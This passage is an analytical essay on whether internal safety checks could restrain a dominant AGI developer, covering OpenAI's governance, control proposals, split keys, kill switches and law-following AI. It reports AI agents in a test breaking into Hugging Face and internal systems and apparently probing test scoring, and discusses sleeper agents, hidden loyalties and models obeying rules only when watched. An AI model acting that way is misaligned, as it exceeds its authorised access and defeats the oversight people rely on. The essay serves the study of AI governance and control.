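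The attack came to light because the agents had broken into somebody else's computers. They had also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys there. If they had broken into only OpenAI's systems, no outside victim would have called the police, and OpenAI, which had missed the meaning of the message board for about two months, would have had to find the problem itself. Mercury in a public creek eventually gave outsiders similar evidence about the nuclear weapons plants.

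Other developers had similar accidents. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access. OpenAI's announcement may have led Anthropic to look harder at its records, though the dates alone can't prove it.

### What outside investigators added

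On August 26, the same day OpenAI released its technical report, two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. According to the investigation, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

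This gave outsiders a second account of the incident, from people who did not work for the company whose mistakes had caused it. But neither group had the legal power to demand emails and other records, as an inspector general could, so they could study only what OpenAI agreed to show them. They also investigated the agents more than the managers. Their findings explain how hundreds of AI systems came to cooperate in an attack, but not who at OpenAI decided to resume the tests on July 7 or what the committee had heard by then, which an outside enforcer would most need to know.

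OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's internal investigation. That is the committee's job under the 2025 agreement, but it would then be examining a failure that raises questions about its own oversight.

### Who decided to pause

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and would tighten its safeguards. Its largest training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI made the decision itself, and no court or attorney general is known to have ordered it. The company has not said whether the committee asked for it.

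OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence for voluntary restraint than it first appears. No one forced the company to give up valuable time in a very competitive business, but almost everything that might have pushed it from outside had already happened. Hugging Face had gone to the police a month before, reporters had written about the secret message board, and OpenAI's staff had just described the breach at a large security conference. On June 27 and July 7, when only insiders knew about the problem, the company decided to keep testing, and it paused only after the problem was public.

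The difference has other possible explanations besides exposure. In June the staff had seen odd behaviour in a test, but by August they knew that their models had attacked another company, which is a good reason to stop whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI had also found that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, might be approaching what it calls a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it paused some of the work partly for that reason. So the pause fits the dependence thesis without proving it. A fairer test would be a pause that a developer kept secret and nobody outside had any reason to demand. Kolter's two delays come closer to that than anything OpenAI did in August.

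The pause lasted two weeks and set OpenAI back much less than dropping a model would have. The largest run restarted two days after the investigators published their findings. OpenAI then designated Astra as its first model with Critical hacking abilities and began releasing it to customers in early September.

### What the law requires and what OpenAI only promises

OpenAI's main safety rules are in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that commits it to assess dangerous capabilities and to stop developing any model that reaches the Critical level. The company wrote the framework and can change it. By September 2026 the framework was 17 months old, although it calls for a review at least once a year. It did not mention the restructuring or the committee's power to halt a release. It also left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which had still not appeared when OpenAI announced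 that it had a Critical model. Not For Private Gain concluded that the company was improvising its protections for Astra. OpenAI had, however, promised in August to update the framework.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in order to comply with two laws. One is SB 53, a Californian statute that penalises large AI developers for breaking the safety frameworks they publish. The other is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The new document is noticeably weaker than the old one, as Not For Private Gain's comparison shows:

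| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (backed by law) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a Critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Tests by outside experts | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Who judges whether safeguards are good enough | A named internal advisory group | Not assigned to that group |
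| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write easier ones. Outside backing can therefore weaken the check it is meant to support, a possibility that none of the writers on American government discussed earlier seem to have considered. Not For Private Gain argues that the gap casts serious doubt on whether OpenAI means to keep the stricter promises. That may be too harsh, because a cautious lawyer would advise any company to promise as little as possible where a regulator can fine it, whatever its managers intended. When Astra approached the Critical level in August, OpenAI did pause some of the work under the framework that no outsider can directly enforce.

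The legal framework is weakest for unreleased models, which are the most relevant to a sole AGI developer. The Hugging Face attack came from models that no customer had used. A power to block releases would not restrain a developer that kept its best systems for itself. Rules for internal use might, but OpenAI's are mostly in the voluntary document.

In its Charter, a statement of principles from its early years, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The California memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter, and Delaware requires it to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Neither agreement specifies how to decide whether these conditions had been met, and most of the directors who would have to decide run or oversee the company that would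 have to stop competing.

Two smaller obligations will show fairly soon how seriously OpenAI and the attorneys general take their agreement. By late October 2026, a second director must join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board. As of early September, OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors it added in July sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI must also publish its first annual report on its progress towards the mission. The agreement leaves the contents almost entirely to OpenAI, so the company need not disclose when the committee learned about the message board or which releases the committee delayed.

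## Which ordinary checks would survive inside a sole AGI developer

OpenAI still has to contend with competitors, two attorneys general and many reporters. A sole AGI developer would have no competitor of equal strength, but that alone would not free it from courts or governments. Internal checks would face a much harder test if the developer had also escaped every outside enforcer.

No sole AGI developer exists, but people who run AI companies do discuss the possibility. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* says Altman reportedly described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff. In one, an international body oversees all the leading developers. In another, those developers merge their research into an international consortium. In the third, a company with self-improving AI becomes rich enough to cut its rivals off from the chips they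 need, or "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman favoured the first and called the third terrible.

### Four ways to escape outside enforcers

The simplest way is secrecy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) studies internal deployment, in which a company makes an AI system available only to itself. Companies already do this before a release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Stix and her colleagues worry that a company whose AI can do AI research may stop releasing its best systems, because they would be worth more as researchers than as products and because competitors would learn less about them.

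They offer a rough calculation based on a 2024 estimate that AI algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a developer can get the same performance with a third of the computing power a year later. If AI researchers raised this to ninefold, the company would make a year's progress in six months. (They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling; at triple the rate, a year's progress would take four months.) The speedup would require no new data centres, so outsiders who track chip orders or electricity use might not notice it.

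Secrecy removes the press as a check first, then the courts and the legislature, since nobody can sue or legislate over something they have never heard of. But it does not remove outsiders who already work inside the developer. After the Hugging Face attack, leading American developers agreed in a White House accord to embed third-party evaluators in their labs, according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a Townhall opinion column. Such evaluators would make secrecy much harder, though they would still need somebody to report to.

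A developer could also capture its enforcers by influencing who oversees it or by making its overseers depend on it. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments might come to rely on advice from a company's internal AI systems. Capture mainly stops regulators and legislators from acting as checks. Reporters could still publish and some judges might still rule against the developer, but the officials needed to act on those stories and rulings would no longer want to.

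Legal immunity mainly removes the courts and the regulators who need courts to enforce their orders. A state project could claim immunity, much as the Energy Department claimed that federal waste law did not apply to its weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The attorneys general who won concessions from OpenAI would probably have little power over a federal project. The national legislature could still cut the project's funding, but only if it knew enough about the project to see a reason to. If a president were running the project, the official best placed to supervise it would also be the leader its internal checks have to restrain.

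Finally, a developer could become too powerful for any of the enforcers to restrain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how this could happen after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves AI soon produces systems far beyond human ability. The first project to get there might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other states and stop anyone else from catching up. A court could still rule against the project, but nobody could enforce the ruling. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. It depends on an explosion that is fast, lasts a long time and needs little help from outside the project, and nobody yet knows whether one would be like that.

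Forethought also thinks a private company is less likely than a state project to reach this position. The company's government starts with far more armed force, can watch what the company is doing, and can take it over if it looks too strong. Only other governments could check a government's own project, by threatening war or withholding essential parts of the chip supply. This argument is weakest in assuming that a government can see how powerful a company is becoming. If Stix and colleagues are right that very fast progress may leave no visible signs, a developer could use secrecy to become strong enough to resist its government before the government recognised the danger.

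In the override condition, secrecy lowers p, the chance of a penalty, by keeping enforcers from learning of an override. Capture also lowers p, because captured enforcers do nothing about the overrides they learn of. Immunity and superior power reduce S, the size of the penalty. Any of these, if strong enough, brings pS close to zero and leaves only R, the consequences insiders can impose on their own.

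### Six checks without backing

Job protection would probably weaken the most. A rule against firing a safety researcher for an unwelcome finding works only if somebody can order the company to take her back or pay her. Her contract might even leave her worse off. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, according to AIWI, a whistleblower initiative. An employee would need a court to recover equity that a company withheld on its own. The researcher's remaining protection is that some colleagues may leave or stop cooperating if they all see that she lost her job for honest work. The captains in Myerson's model do this when a ruler cheats one of them.

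An internal tribunal would no longer have courts to hear appeals from its rulings or any way to make leaders obey them. Leaders would still have a reason to keep it, because someone has to settle disputes between teams over computing power or credit, and staff accept a loss more readily from a neutral judge. The tribunal could therefore still restrain department heads, but a ruling against the chief executive would only be advice. Presidents could treat the Office of Legal Counsel's rulings in roughly the same way, even though courts existed.

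Inspectors would survive for a similar reason. A chief executive wants to know if a team is hiding bad test results or copying the company's models, and an inspector can find out. China's rulers have supported inspectors for centuries because inspectors tell them what their officials are hiding. But an inspector who investigated the chief executive would have nobody to report to and would probably soon lose access to the records.

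A dissent channel works partly because the leader fears that a memo will reach outsiders. AIWI has collected six named whistleblowers' cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. In the successes it highlights, outsiders did the enforcing. One insider's testimony helped shape online safety laws in the European Union and Britain, and another's reports to American regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. This sample is biased, because the public doesn't hear about memos that persuade a manager. Without outsiders, a dissent channel could still correct a badly informed leader, as Comey may have done with Bush. It would do more if colleagues could also read the objections, because they would learn how many others agreed.

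A reorganisation could eliminate a rival safety office that only gives advice, as happened to two of OpenAI's safety teams. The office would be much harder to close if it controlled something the rest of the company needed. Its staff might run the only tests that engineers trust, or be the only people who know how to stop a new model from deceiving its users. The company's leaders could not then close the office without hurting their own work, at least until other people or AI systems learned to do the same thing.

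Whether a mandatory sign-off works depends on what happens when the signature is missing. In March 2004, Gonzales signed in place of the attorney general, and at first the NSA carried on. Without courts, a rule that a safety chief must approve each training run would be just as easy to get around if the engineers were willing to start the run without her approval. The rule would keep some force if the engineers refused, which would make them the real check, or if the computers could not start without her, which would make the real check whoever can change the computers' settings.

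### Why leaders might still hold back

None of these offices would have much force of its own, so restraint would depend largely on whether the leaders had other reasons for it. The most obvious reason is their need for skilled staff. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites AI researchers' salaries as a sign of their bargaining power, and suggests that they organise around shared limits on how their employers use AI. Researchers and other staff have begun to act together. Townhall reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter urging the industry to slow down, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for slower progress. But the letter was public, and the hacking that prompted it had already alarmed people outside the labs, so it is little evidence of what staff could achieve out of public view.

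A sole developer's staff might also have less leverage than AI developers' staff have today. OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Someone who quit a sole developer would have nowhere comparable to go. But if the developer already employed nearly everyone with the necessary skills, it would struggle to replace anyone who left. Which effect would be larger probably depends on whether the staff acted together, as OpenAI's did.

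Professional norms can restrain people who have no such leverage. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. But South Korea's legislature was voting to end martial law that night, and any commander could guess that prosecutors might later ask what he had done. The case therefore doesn't show that soldiers would refuse illegal orders if there were no legislature or court to vindicate them.

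Norms also fail when people risk much less by keeping them. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how an employee spent several months asking people to help keep the company's commitment not to support autonomous weapons. Many of them were senior and had reputations for caring about AI ethics, but nearly all declined. This is one disappointed person's account, and some of those who declined may have disagreed with the employee about the policy or the tactics. Still, they had a free press and other employers to turn to, and most chose not to speak up.

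Quarrels among leaders might work better, because senior people have resources of their own. A chief scientist who distrusts the chief executive can gather evidence against him, as Sutskever did. But directors and shareholders would be in a weak position if the developer became very powerful. In its note on world government, Forethought warns that once the company had AGI, a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it. Much would depend on who could use the best AI. Stix and colleagues describe access for the whole company, for selected teams, for a handful of leaders or, at the extreme, for the chief executive alone. Two leaders with equal access could check each other, but a leader who had cut off his colleagues' access on security grounds would have little to fear from their disagreement.

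Leaders may also fear being held to account later, because secrets come out and governments change. In 2009, for example, the Obama administration released more of the Bush administration's legal memos on interrogation. A sole developer's leaders could not be sure of escaping accountability forever. But this fear can also give leaders who have already broken the rules another reason to hold on to power. The fear would also weaken if AI could keep leaders in power indefinitely, which is one of the dangers Forethought raises.

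### Replacing people who could refuse

The developer's own AI is the most serious threat to these remaining restraints. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them. Those people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell somebody about it. AI that did their jobs and obeyed one person would remove all of these possibilities. Stix and colleagues add that a company could train its AI systems not to strike.

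Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, and it does not assume that AI would be obedient by default. But it describes how a company could end up with obedient AI without any conspiracy. A developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but management overrules them, saying this would slow the work down. The system will then carry out harmful orders that no law forbids, which could include building a hidden loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation of AI. Later generations could pass that loyalty on, and few people might be in a position to notice because the engineers who used to check the code would be gone.

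This would weaken the formal checks too, because an inspector learns things largely by talking to staff, and a dissent channel works only if somebody dissents.

So far developers have not replaced their researchers with AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research, which suggests he did not think existing models had done so. Stix and colleagues collected earlier forecasts. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI might write essentially all code within a year, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave 2029 as his median guess for when AI would fully automate his own job. Automating a researcher's job could take longer than automating coding because a researcher also has to choose the question and judge the result.

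Outsiders cannot easily verify how much of the process any company has automated. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, where most of Stix's co-authors worked, has called for companies to report this to the government.

The share of work that AI does is also an imperfect guide to how much leverage the staff have left. If AI did 95% of the research and the rest required ten particular people, those ten could stop everything, and each would have more leverage than any researcher does now. But a leader who wants to do one forbidden thing only needs AI that can do that job without the people who would object. Staff could therefore lose the ability to block secret projects by refusing to work on them long before the developer could run without staff.

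However, AI could make monitoring much better. In its policy paper, Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can search. A developer could log every instruction its leaders gave, and train its systems to refuse unlawful orders and report them to several independent people. These systems might be harder to corrupt than human staff, since nobody could bribe them and they have no families to threaten. Boaz Barak, as summarised by thezvi, also thinks AI monitoring could help people stay in control of AI, though he does not think the industry is on course to achieve this.

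Inside a sole developer, the leaders would control the monitors as well as the systems they monitored. A chief executive could use the monitoring logs to find disloyal employees, and alerts would be useful only if they reached someone he could not overrule. Monitors can also fail because nobody switches them on, as happened at OpenAI in 2026 during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A leader could overcome refusals by AI more easily than refusals by people. If a thousand engineers object, he has to persuade or replace many of them, but he may have to retrain a model only once to stop a thousand copies of it from objecting. AI could greatly strengthen internal checks if several parties had to approve any change to the model or the logs, but without that requirement it would mostly strengthen the person in charge.

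### The override condition with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how these changes combine. Suppose a chief executive would gain 10 by ignoring a safety chief who has refused to approve a training run (G = 10). There is a 30% chance that an outside enforcer finds out and acts (p = 0.3), and the penalty would be 40 (S = 40). He would also lose 3 from staff slowing down or resigning (R = 3). He overrides the check if G is larger than pS + R.

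| Situation | G | pS | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcers can act | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 3 | He complies (10 < 15) |
| No outside enforcer can act | 10 | 0 | 3 | He overrides (10 > 3) |
| AI has also replaced most of the staff | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | He overrides (10 > 0.5) |
| A second party can also shut down his computers | 10 | 0 | 0.5 + 11 = 11.5 | He complies (10 < 11.5) |

Automation doesn't change the result in the third row, because he was already going to override the check. But it changes which other checks he would ignore. When staff could impose a loss of 3 on him, he had reason to respect a check that blocked a gain of 1 or 2. Once they can impose a loss of only 0.5, almost any gain gives him enough reason to ignore a check.

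Automation also makes the check depend more on outsiders while they can still act. When R is 3, he complies as long as p is at least 17.5%, but when R is 0.5, p has to be nearly 24%. If a government let its oversight slip a little as a developer automated, p could fall below the threshold without the government noticing.

Fear of later accountability would help in this example, but not enough. If he saw a 10% chance of eventually facing the full penalty, that would add 4 to the original staff cost of 3, for a total of 7, which is still short of 10.

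The veto in the last row works because the second party can stop the computers, which would mean a loss of 11 for him. A right to object without that power would add nothing. The veto also has to be reliable. If he thinks he has more than about a 14% chance of getting around it, his expected loss falls below 9.5 and he overrides again. He might also offer the second party a share of the gain in return for not using the veto. If more powerful AI doubled the gain from 10 to 20, a loss of 11 would no longer deter him, though a veto that prevented the training run altogether would still deny him the gain.

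### Whether one project would be easier to oversee

Some people want a single AI project because they think outsiders could control it better. Whether they are right depends partly on how competitors affect a developer's internal checks.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a plan in which the US government merges the leading companies' projects or shuts down all but one. It argues that this would concentrate power. Competitors employ experts who can recognise malpractice at another company and have a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best AI, which makes everyone else stronger. A single project would also be closer to the government, making each less able to resist the other. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to abandon.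 Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was hugely powerful.

*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that when several projects have similar ability, one company's AI can monitor another's, but when there is only one project, there may be nobody outside it who understands its systems well enough to find a hidden loyalty. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might have the same loyalty.

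The case for one project is stronger than these objections suggest. A government with few capable inspectors could put them all in one place, and would have only one set of models to protect from theft. Each extra project also adds another chance of a dangerous mistake. Forethought itself accepts that centralising could reduce racing and allow more investment in safety. Less racing matters for internal checks because one common reason for overriding a safety officer is that a competitor will get ahead while she finishes her tests. Without the competitor, G falls. But a race with China might keep G high, and Forethought thinks China would probably speed up in response to centralisation.

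Others make the argument on democratic grounds. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to oligarchs controlling something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects such calls, which it treats as a familiar reaction to every major new technology. The plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the furthest from centralisation. Developers would delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research would become public and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders.

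The argument that a single project is easier to oversee is strongest while outsiders can still control that project. Concentrating inspectors on one project helps if a legislature or court will act on what they find. If the project escapes the control of both, no competitors remain to constrain it instead. Removing competitors would reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety, but not the temptation to seize power, which is probably greater for a developer that nobody else can match. Several projects therefore look safer than one for preserving internal checks, though a government that could not regulate several might do better with one it watched closely.

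Forethought concluded in 2024 that centralising AGI development would probably be harmful, and that anyone very confident it would be good was mistaken. It also thought that how well a project was designed mattered more than the number of projects. In its 2026 note, it prefers a first AGI project led by a coalition of democratic governments, partly because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They could do so only if each controlled something the project still needed, such as part of the chip supply.

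## Designs meant to hold without an outside enforcer

Several writers have proposed checks for an AGI project that courts and legislatures might one day be unable to control. Most of these checks still rely on an enforcer to stop the project's leaders, physically or politically, from overriding them. That enforcer is either a government that the designers assume will still have power over the project or a new body that they place inside it.

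### Seven features for a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered what safety features the US government should build into an AGI project under its direct control. She took no position on whether such a project is likely or wise. She was mostly worried about accidents and misuse, such as losing control of a model, and did not cover the danger of concentrated power. Her features are unusually detailed and a real project might well copy them, so it is worth asking whether they would restrain a president who wanted to abuse the project, even if the question is slightly unfair to her.

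The last column of the table is an assessment of her features, not part of her proposal.

| Feature | How it works | Does it need a government above the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Technical teams report dangerous capabilities to leaders, auditors and risk monitors. A panel resolves staff objections. | Partly. Reports can circulate without one, but whistleblowers need somebody to enforce their protection. |
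| Pauses | Any member of the technical staff can briefly halt a training run. A board decides whether it resumes. | Partly. The first halt does not need one, but a lasting halt does. |
| Board | Technical experts approve or block large training runs and internal uses of a model. | Yes. Congress gives the board its authority. |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests whether safety practices work. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. | Auditors do if they rely on an inspector general's legal powers. Risk monitors do not, but they can only inform others. |
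| Intelligence and planning | An office tracks rival countries and plans for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. | Yes. Its response to a power grab may require the military. |
| Treaty verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey limits on AI. | Yes. Governments have to make and enforce the treaty. |
| Limits on automated research | The board restricts how far AI may speed up the project's own research. | Yes, because the limits depend on the board. |

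Hastings-Woodhouse wants the risk monitors to have no part in managing risks. The National Research Council warned in a 1983 report that mixing the two jobs can distort estimates of risk, but it did not recommend separate staff. She thinks the stakes of AGI justify going further. Monitors should then estimate risk more honestly, as long as nobody can punish them for a high estimate.

Her pause procedure shows how far a check can go without outside help. Suppose a junior engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. The engineer asks a designated colleague to stop the run, and he does. He has no contact with the model while he holds this post, so it can't talk him out of stopping the run. Within the hour, the engineer has to justify the halt to the auditors and risk monitors. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within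 several more hours, and the board decides whether to resume the run.

These measures would work well when the project's leaders want to hear about accidents. But if the leaders want to continue anyway, they only need to find another engineer willing to restart the run, much as Nixon found a third official willing to dismiss Archibald Cox after two had refused.

The board is supposed to prevent that. Hastings-Woodhouse modelled its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, but she would make its decisions binding. She wrote nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*. Because of that case, a president can now probably dismiss the members of such a board at will.

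Her design would still help in one respect, because the technical teams have to persuade a supermajority of the board at each checkpoint that it is safe to go on. A board without enough members can't approve anything, so the lack of a quorum, which hurt employees at the Merit Systems Protection Board, would here hold up the project. A president who wanted to continue anyway would have to fill the board with loyal members, whom the Senate could reject, or tell the engineers to go on without approval.

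### Splitting the keys

If the computers themselves required several people's approval, telling the engineers to continue would not be enough. Leaders would have to share control of the model's weights, large computing runs and changes to the model's instructions.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A project could encrypt them and use a standard cryptographic technique to divide the key into nine parts, so that any six parts unlock the weights and any five reveal nothing. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for a consortium of states, if it proves technically feasible. Two thirds of the founding states would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

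But locking up one model doesn't stop leaders from training another, so the same parties also need to control the computers. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) describes how several countries could each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres would run only as long as enough messages arrived, so the project would stop if the countries did nothing, as it would under the supermajority rule.

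The chips could also have limits built into them. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses chips that would need a licence to operate and chips that could not be joined into large clusters. She is writing about treaties between countries, but a project could use the same chips to restrain its own leaders. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded that such chips are possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy.

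Changes to a model's instructions are the hardest to control. Developers write a document, called a model spec, that describes how a model should behave, and then train the model to follow it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought suggests that one team write the spec, a second turn it into training data, and a third train the model. Several people would review all the code. After training, the project would store a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places so that people could later check them for tampering.

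A fingerprint can reveal tampering but can't prevent it. Researchers also fine-tune models (train a finished model a little further) all the time for ordinary reasons, and any fine-tuning might remove the rules. Forethought has no complete answer to this and calls for more research.

A leader could bypass split control in several ways. A chief executive who employs all nine key-holders can fire those who refuse and give their keys to others, unless the remaining holders must approve each replacement. Engineers who maintain the software that counts the approvals could disable it. A project also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever physically controls a working data centre might be able to copy them. Tamper-resistant hardware and independent key-holders would make these methods harder, but a leader needs only one to work.

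### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would replace some of the restraint lost when AI takes over the jobs of people who might have refused. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which serve their principal loyally and break the law when they can get away with it.

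They illustrate the danger with an imaginary president running for re-election in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Law-following agents would have refused. The proposal would not require AI to obey every minor regulation, and it would allow some legal risks. It gives priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law, particularly when AI does the work of government officials, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being held to account afterwards.

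Designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders is one of the few proposals that could work when no outside enforcer is left. If the AI reliably refuses, the leader has nobody to carry out the order. But the proposal still relies on somebody independent at an earlier stage, who can refuse to let an agent be deployed. In settings such as government, O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone who wants to use an AI agent to show that it follows the law before getting permission to deploy it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise calls for verification before AI agents receive government power.

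It is also unclear who would interpret the law. A president's lawyers could tell the AI that an order is legal. An AI trained to defer to official legal advice would probably have accepted John Yoo's flawed opinions on the NSA's surveillance programme. One trained to trust its own reading might refuse lawful orders, and its developers would strongly influence how it read the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to consult human lawyers in hard cases. That helps only if the leader doesn't choose the lawyers. An independent panel could settle disputes instead, but it would be a new enforcer inside the project and would need its own protection from the leader.

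The law also has gaps. Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be illegal, so developers would have to prohibit it separately. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions that are harmless when people take them become harmful when AI takes them at superhuman speed or scale. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to AI. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on law-following AI, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

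Retraining is a more serious weakness than interpretation. A leader who controls the weights and enough computing power can train the refusals away. Forethought proposes training AI research systems to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert secret loyalties. If those systems do most of the technical work, a leader would need willing human experts or an AI without such rules.

Developers sometimes keep models without guardrails for research. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use these models, or not training them at all. Not training them is better where practical, because then nobody has to guard them. But a leader with enough experts and computers could still train one.

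Auditors would also have to look for loyalties already hidden in a model. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams of auditors examined a model with a hidden objective that other researchers had planted for the test. The teams that could see the model's training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors therefore need much more than the ability to chat with a model, and the leaders of a sole AGI developer would decide how much access they got. A determined chief executive with better AI than the auditors might also hide an objective more carefully than the researchers did.

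The evidence on whether trained rules hold is not encouraging. OpenAI's model spec requires its models to comply with the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues found it unclear how well the models did so. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that it was still fundamentally difficult to make AI systems resist people trying to get round their rules. Researchers have also built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

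The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is worrying too, since nobody is known to have ordered OpenAI's agents to break into another company. But it doesn't directly test whether AI would refuse a leader's unlawful order, and models in a hacking test may have had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's public products.

A model could also learn to obey the law only when it expects somebody to check. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, warns that unless developers can detect this, they will reward models for pretending to obey the law. Forethought would use monitoring as well as training, because many kinds of misuse take repeated requests that reviewers can spot. But a single harmful response from a military system could be catastrophic, so Forethought recommends keeping AI out of the military until the technology is far more robust.

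### Shares and kill switches

Bostrom would spread control among investors. In one version of his model, a single company, "AGI Corp", sells shares to people, funds and governments around the world, with any one country limited to perhaps 20%. Different classes of shares could carry one, ten or a thousand votes. He prefers this to inventing a new institution because property law is old and familiar, and because powerful people who own shares would lose money if anyone seized the company.

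If the chief executive ignored the shareholders, they would have to go to court. Bostrom acknowledges this. AGI Corp would be subject to the laws of its host country, whose government could block its products or shut down development. Foreign governments could sue in American courts if the company had a public mission and neglected it. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that a legal right to remove a chief executive may not be enough even when courts are available, and without courts, shares would give their owners very little power over the company.

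Some of Bostrom's safeguards are meant to restrain the host government rather than the company. He would put data centres abroad, give foreign countries keys to them, and ask American leaders to promise not to nationalise the company. These measures would protect investors, but they would also make the company harder for the host government, its most powerful outside enforcer, to control. He answers that the company and the government would each have a kind of veto over the other, which is reasonable while neither can overpower the other. However, he expects regulators to fall behind if AI improves very fast, in which case much would depend on the values and competence of whoever was in charge. To help regulators keep up, he suggests placing government representatives inside the company.

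The other proposal for shared ownership takes its name from Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. Countries' votes depended largely on how much they had invested. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. But Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival system, so Intelsat's members did not have a monopoly.

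Forethought's 2026 plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that obey the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would go on sale in stages. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could settle those alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

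The draft treaty attached to the plan is weaker than this. It leaves out the founders' separate agreement and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. Until somebody bought the last 23% of shares, the United States would hold 52 of at most 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could make those decisions alone. The same would be true if companies bought all of the 23%, because their shares carry no votes. This is probably a drafting error, and Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, but a country that wanted to escape its partners' control would look for this kind of gap.

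The physical arrangements matter more than the voting rules, because they might work even if the United States ignored a vote. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and every data centre would have a kill switch that each founder's leaders could use. Each founder would also hold part of the key to the weights, and some founders supply equipment essential to making chips. If American soldiers occupied the data centres in the United States, the other founders could shut those sites down, withhold their parts of the key and stop supplying chip-making equipment.

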